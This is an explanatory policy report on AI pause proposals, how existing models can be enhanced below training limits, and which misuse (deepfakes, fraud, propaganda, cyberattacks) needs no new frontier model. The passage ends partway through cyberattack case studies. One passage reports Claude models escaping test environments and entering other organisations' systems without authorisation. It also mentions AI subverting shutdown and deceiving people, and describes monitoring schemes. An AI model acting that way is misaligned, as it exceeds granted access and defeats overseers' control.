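# Limiting misuse and unintended harm from existing and small AI systems during a pause on large-scale AI development

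## What would a pause stop, and what would keep running?

A pause on AI development is a temporary halt to AI training above a set scale or capability, by law, treaty or agreement among developers. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several since 2023, mostly out of concern that companies will build systems they cannot control. As of 6 December 2026, no general pause is in force.

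Most of the proposals concern models that nobody has built yet. The chatbots, coding tools and image generators already in use would keep working, and the harms that come with them would continue. These harms include misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to hurt someone, and unintended harm, which neither the user nor the maker meant to cause. How much of this harm would continue depends on a handful of technical terms in each proposal.

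### How developers make, run and share a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a computer sets those numbers by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A developer pays for the main training run once and for inference each time someone uses the model, so a ban on training would not by itself stop existing models from running.

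Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the usual measure of a training run's size. The most capable general-purpose models of any given time, known as frontier models, have mostly come from very large runs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. It usually takes a small fraction of the original run's compute.

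A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw those copies.

### The 2023 letter and the calls that followed

The best-known pause proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. The passage appears in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a later US bill. The laboratories did not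 pause. If they had, GPT-4 and weaker models would have stayed on the market, and companies could have kept building products on them.

Later appeals targeted more distant systems rather than the next model. In late 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined tens of thousands of others in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This prohibition would apply to a type of system, without specifying an amount of compute. In September 2026 more than sixty civil-society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Its effect on systems in use would depend on whether "frontier AI" covers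 running the most capable models or only making them.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would instead halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. That would slow the growth of computing power for both training and inference, but existing data centers could keep serving their current models.

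### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades.

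The treaty sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), it bans them.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, the run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can monitor the run and order it to stop.
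- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and face no monitoring.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can already download these open-weight models, but the treaty would forbid companies to train models of this scale from scratch. The technical body could grant exceptions, even above the upper line, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

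Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as "post-training", and the treaty bans such runs above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues judge that it is not feasible to stop people from using these models, but that it is feasible to stop large modifications. Fine-tuning also counts as a training run under the treaty's definitions, so under the general rules anyone could fine-tune an old model freely up to 10^22 FLOP but would need approval from there to 10^23. Changing the prompt or attaching software tools does not alter the weights, so it does not count as training. How much ability people could add within those limits is a separate question.

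To make these limits enforceable, the treaty also restricts hardware, which it measures in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This would slow a secret attempt to train a large new model, but it is a weaker barrier to fine-tuning. By the same arithmetic, an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would pass the 10^23 limit in about 73 days. Doing so would break the treaty, but there would be no inspectors on site to detect it.

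Chips inside the monitored facilities could keep running existing services, and the treaty's commentary names current versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use. Differences in hardware needs would help inspectors tell this apart from training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow cabling could answer questions but could not train a large model. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the operator must power them off, so hosted models could keep running only while verification works.

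The treaty's most contentious part is its limit on research. It would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites outside monitored facilities, AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. A new agency would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. The argument for restricting research is that a fixed compute limit would allow more capable AI as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would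 reach the level of ability that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today.

They acknowledge that the treaty concentrates on training and that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they considered this gap tolerable, because existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by much. If a model could already cause catastrophe through inference, or automate a large part of AI development, they say governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

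That judgement has quickly become dated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. He has a commercial interest in such systems, and "increasingly able" is well short of full automation. Still, anyone adopting the treaty now would find it harder to leave inference for later.

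### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the main pause proposal before the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Under those rules, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

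The pause applies to future development, but the ban could also cover models already in use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as an AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal to or above human ones across a broad range of tasks. The definition also separately covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

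The definition of "superintelligence" covers even AI that only matches human performance. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at about human level (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the definition before anyone modified it.

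The phrase "can easily be modified" extends the ban to more models, but how many depends on who does the modifying and what counts as easy. Read narrowly, it covers a model that a short, inexpensive round of fine-tuning would push over the threshold. Read broadly, it also covers a model that would cross the threshold if someone connected it to software tools or let it use more computation on each answer. The broad reading would include many more of the hosted models now on sale. Open-weight models are harder still to judge, because anyone with a copy could make the change. A model could be lawful in March and banned in April because a stranger had published a cheap way to improve it, even though its developer had changed nothing. Casar's assurance points to a narrow reading, but it comes from a summary, and a court would start from the statute's words.

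The bill also bans systems that display what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the sponsors themselves have attributed such traits to AI that people already use. The objection is persuasive, at least for deception. Amodei, who does not oppose regulation, says that the models of 2023 were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, unlike today's. If the capacity to deceive is enough for a ban, a capable general chatbot probably could not pass. Far fewer systems would fail if regulators had to show that a system deceives people in practice. The weapons criterion could also cover small specialised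 models, since a tool for designing molecules may help someone design a toxin even if it cannot hold a conversation.

For existing systems, the more practical provision may be the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence's power to monitor frontier systems at every stage, including after release, and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Sanders and Casar give subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples. "Supervise" implies that the developer would do the work and the agency would check it. That is at least possible with a hosted model, because the company can retrain it, block certain requests or take it offline, and officials can test the version the public uses. With an open-weight model, the company can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence,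 which runs into the same problem if copies are in private hands. The threat of up to 20 years in prison for violating the bans might deter some of the people who hold copies.

### Pacing and the White House accord

Amodei has proposed "pacing" AI development, which is easily confused with a pause but, as he states explicitly, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align their models (make their behaviour follow their makers' intentions) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan begins with evaluators embedded in each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after the original proposal, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and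 undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might build it first and because he values the benefits.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the initial and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. Both steps leave existing models in service.

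On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

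### The proposals side by side

The entries for the bill rest on the sponsors' summary and public statements, and those for pacing include Anthropic's own voluntary steps.

| Proposal | Hosted models | Downloaded weights | Small training runs | Fine-tuning | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Stay in use | Stay in use | Continue | Continues, unless the result is more powerful than GPT-4 | Continues, apart from training beyond GPT-4 |
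| MIRI draft treaty | Stay in use on monitored chips; go off if verification fails | Stay in use | Free below 10^22 FLOP | For older models: free below 10^22 FLOP, approval needed up to 10^23, banned above | Limits on general AI methods and chips; applications free |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Stay in use unless they meet the definition or show banned traits | Same test, but old copies are hard to reach | Probably continue, depending on what counts as "advanced" | Could bring a model within the ban | Pause on advanced development until rules exist |
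| Amodei's pacing | Stay in use | Stay in use | Continue | Continues | Continues; 14-day wait at Anthropic before new frontier models assist capabilities research |

Only the treaty sets a numerical limit on fine-tuning. None of the four offers a practical way to withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and the treaty proposes none at all.

### Four kinds of system that would remain

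Hosted general models are the chatbots and assistants that most people mean by "AI". Their providers could keep selling them during a pause, and could keep adjusting them under most of the proposals. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so companies and regulators have more ways to intervene with these models than with other AI systems.

People who download a model's weights can use it without going through a provider. Someone running DeepSeek-V3 on rented or privately owned chips can remove its built-in restrictions without anyone else knowing. During a pause, the newest open-weight models would stay as capable as they were when it began, or become more capable as people worked on them.

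Small specialised models do one kind of task, such as predicting a protein's shape or reading a medical scan. Many need so little training compute that they would fall below the treaty's lowest threshold. Others might qualify for an exception, because drug discovery and medical technology are among the uses the treaty's drafters most want to protect. A limit based on size is a poor guide to how dangerous these models are, because the danger depends more on their subject and training data.

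Companies build products and agents on top of models. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools with little human direction, such as reading email, writing and running code, or making purchases. A business could launch a new agent during a pause using an existing model, and the risk would come largely from what the agent has permission to access. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which existing Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from what were meant to be test environments.

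## How much more capable can existing AI become without a large training run?

A model can become more capable after its main training run ends. Developers and users can improve it through post-training enhancement, which includes fine-tuning, software tools, better prompting and more computation per answer. They can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, so small training runs produce better models and finished models need less computation to run. The pause proposals would restrict only some of these routes to greater capability.

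### Putting the gains on one scale

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare. Ten more points in mathematics may be a bigger advance than ten more in general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. To calculate it, a researcher adds the enhancement to a model trained with compute C, records the new score, and estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score. The gain is C′ divided by C. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and given a web browser scores as well as a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP without one, the browser has a gain of 5.

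Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5 on the tests used, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically took less than 1% as much compute as its original training. The table shows eight of the techniques. Its fourth column applies the same percentages to gpt-oss-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The results are only a rough guide, because the percentages come from older models.

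| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training cost | Same share of gpt-oss-120B's training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | Unchanged |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of tests | None | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
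| Prompt to think step by step | Over 9 | None | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent software | Over 10 in coding | None | None | About 80 times higher |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 200 times higher |
| Explanations written by a stronger model | About 10 | 2.5% | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP | Unchanged |
| Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Unchanged |

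Many of these gains are lower bounds, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply to particular tasks, whereas extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything. One method of fine-tuning models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Developers can't get the same gain twice, and they have already built many of these techniques into their products, so further improvement depends on newer methods or on older ones not yet applied to a given model.

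### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually improves a model at one kind of work. The draft treaty would let anyone fine-tune an older model with up to 10^22 FLOP, or up to 10^23 FLOP with approval. Because these limits are fixed, they are tightest for the largest models. For gpt-oss-120B, they are 0.2% and 2% of the original training compute. Teaching it to use a set of tools would need no permission, but fine-tuning it on cleaned scientific text, which would take 10% of the original compute, would be illegal. For a model trained with only 10^23 FLOP, the same 10% would be 10^22 FLOP, the most allowed without permission.

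Whether someone could fine-tune a model in private depends on the hardware they may keep, which under the treaty is at most 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that peak. Sixteen chips would then deliver 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would take:

- about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP;
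- about six months to reach 10^23;
- about five years to reach 10^24.

Training would take the shorter times that Scher and colleagues calculated if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and ran at half their peak speed. Even under the slower assumptions, a small firm could teach gpt-oss-120B to use tools in about nine days. Building a new model of that size on the same chips would take about 25 years.

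The percentages in the table date from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. It may need a larger share of compute than older kinds of fine-tuning, and if so, the treaty's limits would restrict it more.

### Tools, prompts and agent software

Connecting a model to software can make up for its small size. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It scored higher on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train.

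Agent software often needs no fine-tuning. An ordinary program splits a job into parts, hands them to copies of the model, stores notes between steps and lets the model retry after a failure. Building it mainly takes a programmer's time, and running it increases the inference bill. The treaty's limits on training do not apply to such software, though the Sanders–Casar bill might if read broadly.

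Far more people can enhance an existing model than can train a frontier one, and Davidson and colleagues expect some of them to extend models in ways the developer did not foresee, such as by connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. They recommend a safety buffer, meaning that a developer or regulator would require protective measures at a level of ability somewhat below the one considered dangerous, to allow for later enhancements. It would make sense for officials to take the same precaution when deciding which existing models may stay in use during a pause, although nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Many enhancements work only on models above a certain size, so tests on a weak model can understate how much the same enhancement would improve a strong one.

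### More computation per answer

Someone who wants a better answer can also pay for more inference, most simply by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. On two mathematics tests, adding this step to a model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text raised the estimated gain from at least 67 to at least 2,000, while each answer cost at least 64 times as much. The extra cost is large for a company with millions of users but small for one person with one hard problem, and some kinds of misuse require only a few good answers.

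Since September 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift to such models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI ability. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The comparison covers new models as well as improved old ones, so it probably overstates what extra inference could do for a model that already exists.

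The treaty would limit the further training needed to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, but an existing reasoning model can think for longer without more training. The practical limit on longer thinking is the supply of chips, which has been growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A moratorium on new data centers and the treaty's restrictions on chip research would both slow this growth, but neither would stop companies from using the chips they have to give longer answers to fewer questions.

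### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers many questions, often with detailed explanations, and a developer trains a weaker model (the student) on the answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at about 10 across a range of tests, for 2.5% of the student's original training compute. At that rate, distilling into gpt-oss-120B would break the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP. Distilling into a student that took 10^23 FLOP to train would need only 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well within what anyone may use freely. The 2023 letter and Amodei's pacing plan would allow both.

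A pause would stop the strongest teacher models from getting much stronger. Distillation would mostly spread existing abilities to models that are smaller, cheaper or easier to download, and these student models would probably level off near their teachers' abilities. A related method isn't limited by a teacher's ability. A model writes its own programming puzzles and solutions, runs the solutions to see which ones work, and trains on those. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this uses about 0.04% of the original training compute. The method needs an automatic way to check answers, so it suits programming and mathematics much better than fields where errors only show up in a laboratory.

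### Better training algorithms

Algorithmic progress means that a developer can train an equally good model with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. It affects new models, including the small ones that a pause would allow. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, after four years a training run of any permitted size would match one 81 times larger today (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Even a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval and takes 18 days on 16 chips, would match a run of about 8 × 10^23 FLOP today, which is close to the size at which the treaty bans training altogether.

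The threefold rate is uncertain, and there is evidence that it would be lower for people with little compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency multiplying by 2.83 each year. To find out where those gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for techniques they had not tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

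Most of the remainder seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters using the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, which underlies today's chatbots. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this widening gap to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the change of design alone. Combined with their other estimates, this gives a total improvement of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

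In the worked example, four years of progress at 2.1-fold a year would give a factor of about 19 instead of 81. A 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is roughly 1.5-fold a year, which would give a factor of about 5 after four years.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A method that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment, and researchers who cannot run large experiments might discard it. This supports the case for a pause on large runs, but under the treaty the effect would apply only to methods that nobody has found yet. The Transformer's advantage, for example, is already large at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the treaty allows approved runs almost 80 times that size. The finding also rests on a very long extrapolation from tiny models, and it leaves out reasoning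 models, most improvements in training data and everything since 2023.

Governments could respond to algorithmic progress by restricting research, as the treaty does, or lowering the compute limit over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours having an expert panel regularly revise the limit, adjusting it when a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. The paper accepts that ability tests are still imprecise and that the limit would need a wide safety margin. Lowering the limit would not affect models already trained under the old one.

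### Cheaper inference

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell faster for mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly for games. They warn that test scores are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

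Cheaper inference makes the more expensive techniques in the table affordable. For example, picking the best of 100 answers multiplies the cost of each final answer by about 200. If prices fell 13-fold a year, two years of decline would almost cancel out that increase.

A pause might slow the fall in the price of a given level of performance, because part of that fall comes from newly trained models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. OpenAI had to train Luna, and whether a company could train a similar successor during a pause would depend on how much compute it needed. Other causes would continue, such as competition between providers, better software for running models and, if the rules allowed it, better chips.

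In Roodman and Bye's data, the decline also slows with time. The cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first achieved, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. During a long pause, few new levels of ability would appear and the existing ones would grow older, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. It may still be too high, since developers were releasing new models throughout the period Roodman and Bye studied. Yet even at 4.7-fold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about 20 cents after four years.

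### How quickly abilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Leading developers benefit from this too, so they normally stay ahead and encounter new dangers first, even as older abilities spread to others.

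Latecomers can catch up when performance has a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending improves it very little. A pause would act as a legal ceiling. Leaders could no longer turn greater efficiency into much stronger models, but the access effect would continue for everyone below the limit. The gap between leaders and followers should therefore shrink, which would affect how much time defenders have to prepare.

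The best open-weight models are already only months behind publicly available hosted models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index and looked up when a hosted model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, gives about 4.4 months.

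General scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Barry found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, such as coding, data analysis and research design. The best hosted models did well on the clearly defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, in which case the true gap is wider.

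Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. At AI Engineer's 2026 World's Fair, a speaker named Osman predicted that within about 18 months a card with 32 gigabytes of memory would be able to run a new, more efficient model that matches the large open-weight model GLM-5.2. Somebody would have to train that new model.

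All these lags come from a period when everyone was free to train new models, so they do not directly show what would happen in a pause. If the rule stopped only systems stronger than the current best, as the 2023 letter proposed, open-weight developers could keep training and might catch up within months. The treaty would restrict them much more, because it rules out new models even of DeepSeek-V3's size. Developers would have to rely on fine-tuning, distillation and better algorithms. Under either rule, the gap could also close without any training if a leading company published its weights or a thief copied them.

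## Which kinds of misuse need no new frontier model?

Criminals, propagandists and spies can already do a lot with the AI that a pause would leave in use. They were also capable before they had AI, so using AI in a crime does not necessarily make the crime worse. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who have the system with similar people who have only search engines, ordinary software and whatever help they can hire.

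A pause could prevent the harm that the next frontier model would add beyond today's AI. The harm that today's AI adds, compared with having no AI, would continue. These two amounts can be very different for the same crime. If existing software already clones a voice well enough to fool a grandparent, AI adds a lot to phone fraud, but the next model may add almost nothing.

Most of the evidence does not allow either comparison. A company's count of banned accounts shows that people used AI, and a count of victims or stolen records shows harm, but neither shows how much of that harm would have happened anyway. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that policymakers should draw on modelling, adversarial testing and historical cases as well as harm that has already occurred. Their advice matters most for biological weapons, where policymakers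 should not wait for victims before assessing the risk.

### Sexual images and child abuse imagery

Making a sexual image of a real person without their consent takes less capable AI than the other kinds of misuse. The image generator only has to produce a convincing picture, not reason, plan or use tools. Open-weight generators that run on a home computer have been able to do this for several years. The same is true of child sexual abuse imagery.

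People could fake such images before AI, but each one took skill and time. AI removes most of that effort, so one teenager can target a whole class and one offender can produce images in bulk. A fake humiliates its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. Realistic fakes of children also take up the time of investigators, who have to find out whether there is a real child to rescue.

Evidence on abusive sexual images is easier to interpret than evidence on other misuse, because each image that a hotline or police force confirms as AI-generated is itself a harm, not just a use of AI. It is less clear how many of these images people would have made by other means, and a rising count can reflect more searching as well as more images. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, places misuse and crime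 among the AI risks that have already caused considerable real-world harm. This assessment is based on incident records, safety tests and expert judgement, and covers crime in general, not only sexual images.

A pause would do very little to limit the misuse of image generators. People already have them on their computers, and the pictures they produce already pass for photographs, so a better generator would add little.

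### Fraud with cloned voices and faked video

Fraud by voice or video requires speech or a face that stays convincing during a conversation, and a plausible story. Existing systems can produce both. A caller can sound like a relative in trouble or a manager who needs an urgent payment, and a language model can write the script in any major language.

Fraudsters also use language models in schemes that involve no voice cloning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One used a network of fake dating apps to defraud users. Another automated the creation of accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and kept them for later use. A third claimed to sell cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their account credentials. These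 cases show that criminals use AI at many points in a fraud business, but not how much more money victims lose because of it.

Official fraud statistics would be better evidence if they counted AI fraud separately, but that is hard to do well. Victims of phone fraud often can't tell whether software produced the voice, so reports will miss some AI fraud and include some cases where the victim wrongly suspected AI. Even an accurate total for losses "involving AI" would overstate the risk AI adds, because some of those callers would have succeeded without it. Many governments also lack the means to collect such data. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in several areas, including the reporting of AI incidents and near misses.

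AI therefore plausibly adds to the harm from fraud, but the added harm is poorly measured. A pause would not change it much, since voice cloning does not depend on frontier models. Fraud could even grow during a pause if the price of inference kept falling, because a gang could hold more conversations at once for the same money.

### Influence campaigns

An influence campaign needs a language model that can write in the right language and tone, and a large campaign also benefits from an agent that can run many accounts. The users whose operations Anthropic disrupted include state propaganda institutions. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) also mentions state-sponsored groups that spread propaganda.

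Two kinds of test suggest that models are getting better at this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test in which a model has to plan and run a simulated covert campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, a more restricted model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one model could shift another model's opinions in conversation, and found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones.

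Neither test involved a real audience. Propagandists could already hire writers cheaply, and they had more trouble getting people to notice and believe their messages. AI makes writing and translation cheaper and messages easier to tailor, but posts that nobody reads do no damage. To show added harm, a researcher would need evidence that people saw a campaign and then changed what they believed or did. Counts of banned accounts don't provide that evidence, and neither do tests in which one model persuades another.

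A pause might stop campaign agents from becoming better planners, but small open-weight models can already write endless passable propaganda and would still be able to.

### Cyberattacks

Attacking computer systems with AI usually takes a model that writes working code, together with agent software. Both are widely available. Anthropic notes that anyone can download agent software built for attacks.

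Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, 67.3% of those accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware. The figures don't show how many offenders Anthropic missed, how much of the malware worked, or how much of it the same people would have written anyway.

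The case studies in Anthropic's September report go further, because they include real victims:

- In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns.
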